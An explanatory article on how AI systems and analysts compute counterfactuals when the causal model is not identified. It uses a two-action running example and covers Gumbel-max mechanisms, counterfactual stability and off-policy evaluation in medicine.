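# Counterfactual reasoning by AI systems when the causal model is not identified

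## What does it mean for an AI system to ask what would have happened?

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. AI systems use counterfactuals to learn from mistakes, and people use them to investigate what an AI system did. A record of the case shows only what did happen, so the alternative has to be computed from a causal model, a description of what causes what. The same records often fit several causal models, which can give different answers to the same counterfactual question. Collecting more records of the same kind does not show which answer is right.

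In the running example, an agent (a program that chooses actions) can take action 0 or action 1. Action 0 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 1 with probability 0.6, and both figures come from so many trials that sampling error is negligible. On one occasion the agent took action 0 and failed. The counterfactual question is whether action 1 would have succeeded on that occasion.

The probability of 0.6 applies to the next time someone takes action 1. It may not apply to the attempt that failed, because that attempt had its own circumstances, and the failure is evidence about them.

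Such questions arise wherever someone has to learn from a past decision or answer for it. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, start with a death in hospital and ask whether different treatment would have prevented it. A hospital considering a computer-learned treatment policy would similarly want to know whether the policy would have killed patients who lived under their physicians' care, or saved some who died. Courts need counterfactuals to assign fault. A malpractice claimant must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the lapse in care. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the civil standard as "more likely than not", so a verdict can depend on whether a counterfactual probability is above one half.

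Engineers ask what would have happened in order to debug a system. For example, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) looks for the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to get a better outcome. An agent learning from its own failure faces the same problem, usually called credit assignment, of working out which of its many decisions caused the result.

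### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns how often success follows among the cases where the agent happened to take action 1. The second, intervention, concerns how often success would follow if someone imposed action 1. This is an interventional probability, written P(success | do(action 1)), where "do" marks an action set from outside. The third, counterfactuals, also takes into account how the case turned out. An example is the probability that action 1 would have succeeded, given that the agent took action 0 and failed.

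*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example that shows how much the three answers can differ. A quarter of a population has natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the rest survive. Only resistant people develop high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe the drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 per cent of those without.

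If a health official forced a drug on every patient, 25 per cent would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40 per cent would. The drug therefore does harm on average, but 74 per cent of the patients who took it survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not, because doctors gave it mostly to resistant people. Of the patients who went untreated and died, about 2 per cent would have lived had they received the drug. The figure is this low because dying untreated is strong evidence that a patient lacked resistance, and the drug is fatal to such patients. No trial could have measured it directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

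In this population, the first two answers differ because a patient's resistance affects both the prescription and survival. The running example avoids this complication by having the agent choose its action with a coin toss that affects the outcome only through the action. The success rate among cases with action 1 therefore equals the rate when action 1 is imposed. Both are 0.6, and only the third question remains open.

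### Structural causal models and the three steps

Bareinboim and colleagues could compute all three answers because they had written down the complete mechanism. The standard form for doing so is the structural causal model, or SCM. It consists of

- a set of observed variables, such as the treatment and the outcome;
- exogenous noise, the unobserved factors that come from outside the model;
- one equation for each observed variable, which fixes its value from its causes and its noise;
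- a probability distribution over the noise.

Once the noise has a definite value, the equations leave nothing to chance. All the randomness in the outcomes comes from the noise.

To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations and the noise unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, which are the noise, and two observed variables, their sum and their difference. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. An observer who learns that the sum is two can infer that both dice show one, so the difference must be zero. Misreporting the sum as two is an intervention, which doesn't change the dice, so the probability remains 1/6.

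A counterfactual must also take into account what actually happened in the case. Pearl calls the three steps of the computation abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the noise by discarding the values that could not have produced what happened and reweighting the rest. Action replaces the equation for the decision. Prediction solves the altered equations using the updated noise distribution instead of the original one.

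The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) works through a commuter's choice between two routes. On half of all days traffic is bad everywhere. Each route also independently has an accident with probability 1/2, which makes that route bad. One morning the commuter takes route 1 and hits a jam. Would route 0 have been clear? If the commuter were assigned route 0 on an arbitrary day, it would be clear with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, since the day must be good and the route free of accidents. But the jam rules out a good day with no accident on route 1. That leaves three equally likely combinations of day and route 1 conditions, only one of which includes a good day. The chance that the day was good therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the chance that route 0 would have been clear is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

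*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the procedure answers an associational question without the action step and an interventional one without abduction. The commuter's 1/4 came from leaving out abduction. Even with all three steps, the result is usually a probability because several noise values may fit what happened, as *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out, and they may lead to different alternative outcomes. The procedure also uses the noise inferred from the actual case in the altered model. *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (2025) notes that this makes sense only if the noise means the same thing in both.

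Current AI systems skip abduction. Driving world models generate video of how a road scene will continue, and several developers have described theirs as capable of counterfactual prediction. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, Vista and DrivingWorld, on 186 simulated episodes. In a typical episode, a car pulls out of a side street while the camera vehicle drives past, and the question is what the camera would have recorded if the vehicle had accelerated. The models ordinarily receive the new trajectory and the footage from before the car appeared, but not the footage of what followed, and they tend to produce a fluent video without the car.

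Zhang and colleagues could measure the error because a simulator can run the same world twice. They scored each video on a scale where 0 matches a rerun without the event and 1 matches the true alternative. Ordinary predictions averaged between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and on the image encoder used for scoring. When the researchers projected the later footage into the new camera position and let the same unmodified models fill in the gaps, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The setting made the task easier, because the other vehicles followed fixed scripts and the predictions covered one second, so the recording contained much of the answer. Over a longer period, other drivers would react to the manoeuvre, and the footage does not show how, because the manoeuvre never took place.

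In the running example, let the outcome be f(action, noise). The first step keeps the noise values for which f(0, noise) is failure. The second sets the action to 1, and the third calculates what fraction of the kept values' total probability belongs to those for which f(1, noise) is success. These steps require the function f and the distribution of the noise, but the example so far gives only the two success rates.

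### Decisions that unfold in steps

Most of the relevant decisions come in sequence. A physician adjusts a dose, sees how the patient responds and adjusts again. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP specifies the states, the actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Following a policy produces a path, the sequence of states and actions that actually occurred. The running example is an MDP with a single step.

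Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from records produced by another. Hospitals have good reason to want this, since the alternative is to try the new policy on patients. The basic quantity is the difference in expected total reward between the two policies, which depends only on interventional probabilities. Oberst and Sontag wanted to break this difference down by patient, which requires counterfactuals. They proved that the new policy's expected reward equals the average, over recorded episodes, of the reward it would have earned in each one. A reviewer can therefore pick out the episodes that contribute most to the difference and give the charts to a physician, who may see that the policy is relying on something false.

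An MDP cannot supply them. As Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, it gives the chances of each next state under each action, but nothing about what a different action would have done on the occasion in the record. For that, one rewrites the MDP as an SCM:

S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t)),  A(t) = π(S(t))

Here S(t) and A(t) are the state and action at step t, π is the policy, and U(t) is fresh noise that supplies all the randomness in that step. To match the MDP, the noise values u for which f(s, a, u) = s′ must have total probability P(s′ | s, a), for any states s and s′ and action a. There is always a pair of function and noise distribution with this property, and generally more than one.

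With an SCM, we can replay a patient's record of several days to ask what would have happened under a different dose on the first day. The replay starts from the patient's actual first state. We use the recorded move from day one to day two to update the distribution of the first day's noise, then feed that noise and the new dose into f to get probabilities for the state on day two. We do the same for the next day's noise, using the recorded move from day two to day three. By then the replayed patient may be in a state the real patient never reached, but the evidence still applies because each day's noise is the same whatever state the patient is in, and f is defined for every state.

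If the recorded transition at step t went from s(t) to s(t+1) under action a(t), the replay's chance of moving from any state s to s′ under any action a is

P( f(s, a, U(t)) = s′ | f(s(t), a(t), U(t)) = s(t+1) )

Collecting these probabilities for all steps gives what Lally and colleagues call a counterfactual MDP. It has the same states, actions and rewards as the original, but it always starts in the recorded initial state, and its transition probabilities change from step to step because the evidence differs at each step. If the replay is in the recorded state at a given step and takes the recorded action, it moves to the recorded next state with certainty.

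Since the result is again an MDP, ordinary planning methods work on it. Tsirtsis and colleagues used such a method to find the best way to change at most k actions in an observed course of treatment, and tried it on data from cognitive behavioural therapy. When a patient did not improve, the output shows the physician where a few different choices could have helped.

### When an answer is identified

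All of these calculations start from a known SCM, but Lally and colleagues remark that one rarely has it in practice. People have data and whatever assumptions they are prepared to state. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every causal model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. An analyst who picks the wrong model from that set will still get an identified quantity right, but may get an unidentified one wrong. In Pearl's scheme for automated causal inference, the program should label a query about an unidentified quantity "non-identifiable" and stop.

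Identification is separate from sample size. With few records, the estimate of 0.6 might be wrong, and more trials would correct it. Lally and colleagues call this statistical uncertainty and distinguish it from causal uncertainty, which remains even when every probability in the MDP is known exactly. The running example has only causal uncertainty, because its two success rates are exact by assumption.

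Some counterfactuals are identified without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues give the case of an outcome that simply copies its cause, where all models that fit the experimental data give the same counterfactual answer. Likewise, if action 1 succeeded with probability 1, it would also have succeeded on the occasion when action 0 failed, whatever the noise had been. With a success probability of 0.6, action 1 succeeds under some noise values and fails under others, and the answer depends on how these overlap with the values that made action 0 fail.

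## Why can the same data support different answers?

The two actions' success rates do not determine how often both would succeed on the same occasion. On each occasion, the noise determines what either action would do, so there are four possibilities: both actions would succeed, only action 0 would, only action 1 would, or neither would. The counterfactual question is how likely action 1 would have been to succeed, given that action 0 failed. Action 0 fails with probability 0.5, so the answer is the probability that only action 1 would succeed, divided by 0.5.

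### Three models with the same success rates

Three simple SCMs reproduce both rates. In all of them U is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and action 0 succeeds when U is below 0.5. The models differ in how action 1 works:

- In the nested model, action 1 succeeds when U is below 0.6. It succeeds wherever action 0 does, so it never turns a success into a failure.
- In the independent model, action 1 succeeds when a second random number, unrelated to U, is below 0.6.
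- In the offset model, action 1 succeeds when U is above 0.4. The two actions then succeed together as rarely as their rates allow.

| | Nested | Independent | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions succeed | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Only action 0 succeeds | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only action 1 succeeds | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both actions fail | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Success rate of action 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
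| Success rate of action 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that action 1 would have succeeded where action 0 failed | 20% | 60% | 100% |

All three models are plausible. If action 1 uses the same tool as action 0 with a stronger motor, the nested model fits naturally. If the actions call two unrelated web services that are each sometimes down, the independent model fits better. If one action suits wet ground and the other dry ground, the offset model may be close to the truth. Blends of the three can give any percentage between 20 and 100. Under the civil standard of "more likely than not", someone who blames the failure on the choice of action 0 would lose under the nested model and win under the other two.

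Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker example. In a randomised trial, half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. One patient took the treatment and died. In one SCM that fits the trial, the treatment makes no difference to anybody, so this patient would also have died without it. In another, the treatment saves everyone who would have died without it and kills everyone who would have lived, so this patient would have lived without it.

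### Why trials cannot choose between the models

Each attempt shows the outcome of only one action. Trials of each action therefore measure how often it succeeds, whether or not the other action would have succeeded too. Measuring any of the table's first four rows would require both actions' outcomes on the same attempt. In *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025) count three unknowns, because the four probabilities must sum to 1, but only two equations, one from each success rate. Further trials make the two success rates more precise but do not provide a third equation.

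Trying action 1 straight after the failure does not help either, because the new attempt has its own noise. The difficulty is partly logical. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) explains that the evidence includes the action taken, which contradicts the action the question supposes, so no experiment can reproduce both.

Besides simulators, which can rerun a case, some physical experiments are also exceptions. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, study counterfactual distributions that such experiments can sample directly. For example, an experimenter can note which action an agent was about to take and then impose the other one, which shows how the other action performs in cases where the agent would not have chosen it. Because this method conditions on the agent's intention, which exists before the outcome, it cannot show what action 1 would have done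 in an attempt that has already failed.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found a more unusual exception. If a quantum device produced the outcome from the action, an experimenter could feed in a superposition of both actions and get the missing equation from a suitable measurement. Experimenters can't do this with patients or ordinary computer programs.

### More than two outcomes

The same data can support more counterfactual answers when there are more outcomes. Oberst and Sontag consider a step with four possible outcomes. Outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. Outcome 2 was recorded.

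One way to build an SCM for this step is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each outcome, with lengths equal to the outcomes' probabilities. The segment that a random number U falls in determines the outcome. The order of the segments is arbitrary because it doesn't affect how often each outcome occurs.

| | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 1, 2, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 1: 0 to 0.25; 2: 0.25 to 0.5; 3: 0.5 to 0.8; 4: 0.8 to 1 | 1: 0 to 0.25; 2: 0.25 to 0.5; 4: 0.5 to 0.7; 3: 0.7 to 1 |
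| Alternative | 2: 0 to 0.25; 3: 0.25 to 0.5; 4: 0.5 to 1 | 2: 0 to 0.25; 4: 0.25 to 0.75; 3: 0.75 to 1 |
| Counterfactual outcome | 3 | 4 |

In both columns, seeing outcome 2 places U between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, every value in that range produces outcome 3 in the first ordering and outcome 4 in the second, so the two models give conflicting answers, each with certainty. If outcome 3 were death and outcome 4 recovery, the same hospital records would support either conclusion about the alternative treatment. An ordering that begins with outcome 2 implies that the outcome would have stayed the same. The probabilities rule out only outcome 1, because it never happens under the alternative.

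Oberst and Sontag find the first ordering's answer unintuitive because the model switches from outcome 2 to outcome 3, even though the alternative makes 3 less likely and leaves 2 exactly as likely. For this reason, they exclude such models by assumption and propose the Gumbel-max model to do so. They also say that no data could distinguish the orderings.

The same freedom exists when the outcome is a measurement. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial in which patients' health scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average that depends on the dose, about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and scored only 5. Three models that match the trial exactly give different answers for what she would have scored at dose 6. If patients keep their rank when the dose changes, the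 answer is about 6.9. If the ranks reverse, so that those who do worst at one dose do best at the other, it is about 12.6. If the two scores are partly correlated, the answer is a spread of values around 8.

Analysts can assume without noticing that patients keep their rank when the dose changes. De Lara points out that a very common type of model, which adds a random error to the average outcome for the dose, already implies this.

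### How general the problem is

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such disagreement is the norm. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that complete knowledge of one of Pearl's three levels almost never settles every question on the level above. Suppose someone draws an SCM at random from any smooth distribution over the SCMs for a given set of variables. With probability 1, another SCM agrees with it on every interventional probability but disagrees on some counterfactual. Also with probability 1, another SCM agrees with it on every observational probability but disagrees on the effect of some intervention.

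The running example shows why exceptions are rare. Starting from the nested model, we can subtract a small probability ε from both "both actions succeed" and "both actions fail", and add ε to each of the two cases where only one action succeeds. Both success rates stay the same, but the counterfactual probability rises by 2ε. Such a shift is possible in at least one direction unless an action always succeeds or always fails. The general proof can work similarly, by finding two noise values that lead to different responses and swapping those responses with a small probability.

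The theorem rules out getting the full set of counterfactual answers from experimental data alone. Particular counterfactual questions may still have a single answer, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference remains possible because an analyst can add assumptions to the data. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) derives the corollary that a collection of images almost never determines what a particular image would have looked like had something in it been different.

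Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, prove that training a neural network cannot guarantee that it finds the right mechanism, however many records it is trained on. Their argument applies to networks that turn random noise into outcomes, with a separate distribution of outcomes for each action. Suppose the noise has two components, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so that rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged. If f is the true mechanism, a second mechanism can equal f for some actions but, for the others, rotate the noise by some angle before applying f.

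Rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so the two mechanisms produce every outcome equally often under every action and fit the records equally well. A counterfactual, however, takes the noise inferred under one action and reuses it under another. The rotation changes that noise value, so the mechanisms give different answers unless rotating the noise leaves the output of f unchanged. This result holds even with unlimited data, perfect training, a known causal graph and no hidden confounder.

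The counterfactual is identified, however, if the outcome is a single number and the analyst knows that it rises smoothly and strictly with a one-dimensional noise term under every action. Each case then keeps its rank, as Alice did in De Lara's first model. For other cases, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose checking a trained network by training a second one to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first as much as possible about counterfactuals. In a test where the counterfactuals were identified, the second network's fit worsened as soon as they pushed it to disagree. In a test with two-dimensional noise and outcomes, it still fit well until its disagreement with the first network was about as large as the typical change from switching treatment.

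### Is there a right answer to find?

If no experiment can decide between 20, 60 and 100 per cent, the question may have no answer. The statistician Philip Dawid called such counterfactuals metaphysical and argued for confining causal analysis to the effects of interventions. De Lara agrees that the choice is arbitrary and unfalsifiable, but would keep counterfactuals because definitions of harm and individual fairness depend on them. He proposes that analysts state the choice openly, separately from the part of the model that experiments can test.

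*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) defends the 60 per cent answer under a strong condition: the model is causally complete, meaning that it already includes every real factor that affects the outcome. If some randomness still remains, nothing is left that could link what action 0 did to what action 1 would have done. The two outcomes must then be independent, so the failure gives no further information about action 1, which keeps its ordinary chance of 0.6.

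Two success rates cannot show that a model is complete, so this answer also depends on assuming that it is. The answer does not apply if an unrecorded circumstance, such as wet ground, affected both actions. Beckers accepts that completeness is hard to establish in practice and suggests that the best candidates are systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. An engineer may be able to check the assumption for those systems.

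### What more data can settle

The unknown noise mechanism usually comes with two other problems, which have different remedies. One is statistical uncertainty, which can be reduced by collecting more records of the same kind.

The other is a hidden confounder, a variable that influenced both the decision and its outcome but is missing from the record. In the earlier drug example, records without resistance or blood pressure would make a harmful drug look helpful, and adding more of them would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A randomised experiment would fix this, because it breaks the link between resistance and treatment. The running example already randomises with a coin toss, but the mechanism is still unknown.

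Information recorded before each attempt can also narrow the possibilities. Suppose a sensor reading sorts the attempts into two equally common groups. In easy conditions, action 0 succeeds 90 per cent of the time and action 1 always succeeds. In hard conditions, they succeed 10 and 20 per cent of the time. The overall rates are still 0.5 and 0.6. If the recorded failure happened in easy conditions, action 1 would certainly have succeeded. In hard conditions, action 0 fails in 90 attempts out of 100 and action 1 succeeds in 20. At most 10 of those 20 successes can occur in attempts where action 0 would also succeed, so action 1 would have succeeded in between 10 and 20 of the 90 failures, or 11 to 22 per cent. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) uses recorded characteristics in this way. Even when the record includes every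 confounder, its method gives only bounds on the joint distribution of outcomes under different treatments.

*Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) studies characteristics that carry information about the hidden cause of an outcome but do not affect the outcome directly. If patients are grouped by such characteristics, a rule that converts a patient's outcome under one treatment into the outcome under another must work for every group. The more the groups differ, the fewer rules work for all of them. With enough suitably different groups, only one rule does, provided that each outcome corresponds to exactly one value of the hidden cause. If the groups do not differ and the outcome has two or more dimensions, any outcome remains possible for any patient.

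Braun and colleagues tried this on ACTG 175, a well-known randomised trial of HIV drugs that recorded two kinds of blood cell count. With this extra information, their test firmly rejected a mirror-image rule but could not distinguish between two standard rules, which can give different answers for the same patient.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

For some purposes the mechanism does not matter. An agent deciding what to do next time should prefer action 1 in all three models, because 0.6 exceeds 0.5. A policy's average performance also does not depend on the mechanism, even when someone computes that average from counterfactuals.

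The proof of Oberst and Sontag's result about averaging over recorded episodes shows why. Let τ be a recorded path under the old policy, u all the noise in an episode, and R(u) the total reward that the new policy would earn with that noise. The counterfactual value of one record is the average of R(u) over the noise values that fit it, weighted by P(u | τ). Averaging over all records gives

Σ_τ P(τ) Σ_u P(u | τ) R(u) = Σ_u R(u) Σ_τ P(τ, u) = Σ_u P(u) R(u)

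The first step multiplies the probabilities and changes the order of the sums. The second sums over all paths, which leaves the original distribution of the noise. That distribution is the same under either policy, so the last expression is the expected reward of running the new policy. The transition probabilities and rewards of the MDP determine this interventional quantity, so every compatible SCM must give the same total, though SCMs may divide it differently among the records.

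In the running example, half of the attempts with action 0 fail and half succeed. Under the nested model, action 1 would have succeeded in 20 per cent of the failures and all of the successes, which gives an overall success rate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Under the offset model, action 1 would have succeeded in all of the failures and 20 per cent of the successes, which gives the same overall rate, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

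The result requires a correct transition model and no hidden confounder. When these conditions failed in Oberst and Sontag's experiments with a sepsis simulator, the learned model greatly overestimated how well a policy would do. They learned a treatment policy from 1,000 simulated patients, with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death, and repeated this 100 times. When they hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the model, it predicted an average reward of 0.81 for the policy. The true average was −0.27, well below the 0.31 of the policy that had produced the records. With nothing hidden, the model still predicted 0.58 against a true −0.19, because it now had about 1,440 states to learn from the same number of patients. In the one run they examined closely, averaging over counterfactual replays gave a figure about as optimistic as the model's direct prediction. The averaging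 result implies that the replays inherit the transition model's errors and that no other choice of noise mechanism would have corrected the average.

The protection covers averages over all recorded cases, or over groups defined by what was known before the first decision, but not over groups selected by their outcomes. Suppose the agent used action 0 a thousand times and failed in 500 of them. Under the nested model, action 1 would have prevented 100 of those failures and caused no new ones. Under the independent model, it would have prevented 300 and caused 200, and under the offset model, it would have prevented 500 and caused 400. The net gain is 100 successes under each model, but the number of failures that action 1 would have prevented ranges from 100 to 500.

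The assumed noise mechanism matters when replays are used to pick out individual patients for review. In Oberst and Sontag's sepsis example, 10 per cent of the records were of patients who died but who, according to the replays, would most likely have lived under the new policy. Assuming a different mechanism can change how many patients are on such a list, and which ones, even when the policy's average score stays the same.

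## Does assuming a plausible causal model solve the problem?

Most analysts assume a noise mechanism to get a single answer. They estimate the transition probabilities from data, add a mechanism that reproduces them, and compute every counterfactual as if that mechanism were true. Since all compatible mechanisms fit the data equally well, analysts have to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether the answers look reasonable or the calculation is convenient.

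### The Gumbel-max model

For decisions with a finite number of outcomes, the most popular choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for counterfactuals. It treats each transition as a contest. Every possible outcome j gets a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number of its own, and the highest score wins:

outcome = the j with the largest value of log p(j) + g(j)

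The numbers g(j) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. A computer can generate each one as −log(−log u), with u uniform between 0 and 1. With this distribution, the model selects outcome j with probability exactly p(j). It can therefore reproduce any transition probabilities, and an analyst can add it to an existing MDP without estimating anything else. Programmers also use this selection method to draw random outcomes, such as a language model's next word.

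A different action changes the probabilities but not the Gumbel numbers. Abduction therefore means finding Gumbel numbers that fit the record. The simplest way is to draw complete sets at random and discard those in which the recorded outcome does not win, but this wastes most of the draws when the recorded outcome is rare. A faster method relies on the fact that the winning score has the same distribution whichever outcome wins:

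1. Draw the winning score from the standard Gumbel distribution and give it to the recorded outcome.
2. Draw every other score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log p(j) and cut off at the winning score.
3. Subtract log p(j) from each score, which leaves g(j).
4. Add the log-probabilities under the alternative action and see which outcome wins now.

Repeating this many times gives the counterfactual probabilities. One of them has an exact formula. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, show that outcome i would occur under both actions with probability

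1 / (1 + Σ max( p(j)/p(i), p′(j)/p′(i) ))

where p and p′ are the probabilities under the action taken and the alternative, and the sum runs over all outcomes other than i. In the running example, the probability of failing under both actions is 1/(1 + 0.6/0.4) = 0.4. Action 0 fails half the time, so action 1 would also have failed in 80 per cent of those cases and succeeded in 20 per cent. The Gumbel-max model thus gives the same answer as the nested model.

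### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. The intuition is that the outcome should change only if the alternative action favours some other outcome more than the one that occurred. Formally, if the recorded outcome is i, a different outcome j is impossible in the counterfactual case whenever

p′(i)/p(i) ≥ p′(j)/p(j)

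The Gumbel-max model meets the condition because switching actions adds log(p′/p) to each outcome's score. Outcome i scored higher than outcome j before the switch. If i's score gains at least as much as j's, i still scores higher, so j cannot occur.

In Oberst and Sontag's step with four outcomes, the recorded outcome was 2. The alternative action leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged, but multiplies that of outcome 3 by 0.83 and that of outcome 4 by 2.5. Stability therefore rules out outcome 3, which Oberst and Sontag found unintuitive as an answer. The formula above gives outcome 2 a probability of 77 per cent, which leaves 23 per cent for outcome 4.

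### Searching for a better course of therapy

Tsirtsis and colleagues built their search for better past actions on this model. The search works backwards from the end of the record. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with at most c changes of action still allowed. It is the larger of two values:

- keeping the recorded action: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) h(s′, r − 1, c)
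- taking the best other action: R(s, a′) + Σ P(s′) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Each P(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ in the replay, which comes from the Gumbel-max model.

Tsirtsis and colleagues took the therapy data from a clinical trial on depression, using the records of 73 patients who attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session from a list of eleven. For most patients, the best replay improved the total outcome only slightly, which the researchers took to mean that the therapists had chosen almost optimally. For a fifth of the patients, the gain was above 3 per cent.

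One patient's outcome would have improved by 9.5 per cent with at most three changes. The search repeatedly recommended replacing cognitive restructuring, which targets patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, especially around session 10, when the depression had begun to worsen again. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible because restructuring is very hard to do with severely depressed patients. Her reason applies to any such patient, so it supports a general rule for therapists but cannot confirm that this patient would have recovered.

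Tsirtsis and colleagues say the usefulness of their explanations "crucially depends" on the assumed causal model, and they recommend trying other models. They also warn readers not to take the results as evidence of malpractice.

### What stability leaves open

Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any other model satisfied stability for every set of probabilities. If no other model did, accepting stability would determine the answer. Their four-outcome step shows how much stability can leave undecided when only the example's two actions are available. The table uses the earlier construction, in which the outcomes divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments.

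| Model | Satisfies stability? | What would have happened instead of outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Segments in order 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | Outcome 3 |
| Segments in order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Yes | Outcome 4 |
| Segments in order 2, 4, 3, 1 | Yes | Outcome 2 again |
| Gumbel-max | Yes | Outcome 2 (77%) or outcome 4 (23%) |

If outcome 2 were death and outcome 4 recovery, an analyst who assumed stability could still report any chance of recovery from 0 to 100 per cent.

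*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) uses a model of breast cancer to answer the open question of whether there is only one stable model. In its example, an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a patient's scans, she dies, and a court wants to know whether she would have lived if she had been scanned. The paper computes the lowest and highest probabilities of her survival that stable models allow. In one scenario these differ by up to about five percentage points, so there is more than one stable model.

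They also found that stability can permit the kind of answer it seems designed to exclude. Suppose a patient's outcome is "bad" with probability 0.2, "better" with probability 0.3 and "best" with probability 0.5 without treatment, and that these probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with treatment. Treatment makes the best outcome more likely and the bad one no more likely. But it cuts the probability of "better" by a third, so "bad" becomes more likely relative to "better". For an untreated patient whose outcome was "better", stability therefore allows that treatment would have made the outcome worse.

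The Gumbel-max model assigns this result some probability. When the formula of Lorberbom and colleagues is applied to each outcome in turn, the treated patient would have stayed at "better" with probability 67 per cent, moved to "best" with 27 per cent and dropped to "bad" with 6 per cent. A doctor who knows that the treatment never harms anyone should reject the 6 per cent figure. Haugh and Singal call this assumption pathwise monotonicity. In this example, it allows only one answer, which is a probability of two thirds for "better" and one third for "best".

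The Gumbel-max model also changes the outcome more often than necessary. In the four-outcome step, outcome 2 is equally likely under both actions, and some compatible models never change it, but the Gumbel-max model changes it 23 per cent of the time. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that when there are three or more outcomes, no single mechanism can keep the outcome the same as often as possible for every pair of distributions. Another mechanism could at most double the overall chance that the outcome stays the same.

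The formula has a natural interpretation in economics, where it originated: it describes a person who picks the option with the highest utility, and the random numbers can represent that person's unrecorded tastes. It is much less clear what they would represent in a patient's body. Haugh and Singal conclude that justifying stability requires knowledge of the particular application, and that the condition's general appeal is not enough.

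### Choosing a mechanism for its precision

Lorberbom and colleagues choose the mechanism by optimisation. The analyst gives each outcome a numerical reward, then selects the compatible mechanism that minimises the variance of the estimated difference between two actions.

In the running example, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The result of action 1 minus the result of action 0 under the same noise averages 0.1 in all three models. The variance of the difference is 0.09 in the nested model, 0.49 in the independent model and 0.89 in the offset model. Estimating the average by simulation to the same precision would therefore take about ten times as many pairs with the offset model as with the nested one. Minimising the variance selects the nested model, which gives the answer of 20 per cent.

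Lorberbom and colleagues train a neural network to search over many mechanisms. Their main design first draws a hidden category at random, independently of the action. The network gives each category its own outcome probabilities, which must average to the known ones, and Gumbel-max then selects an outcome using the drawn category's probabilities. In a test with randomly drawn probabilities and rewards that rose from one outcome to the next, the variance was 14.0 for Gumbel-max alone and 8.8 for the learned mechanism, compared with a lowest possible value of 8.1.

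Low variance is a good reason to use a mechanism for estimating an average, but not a reason to believe what it implies about a single case. Every compatible mechanism gives the same average, so choosing one with low variance simply saves computing time. If one action works better on wet ground and the other on dry ground, the offset model describes the world better, even if it requires more simulations.

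The selected mechanism also depends on the rewards. In their experiments, Lorberbom and colleagues drew new random rewards for each trial and fitted the mechanism again. Two hospitals that have identical records but score outcomes differently could therefore reach different conclusions about what would have happened to the same patient, even though this cannot depend on how an analyst later scores the outcome.

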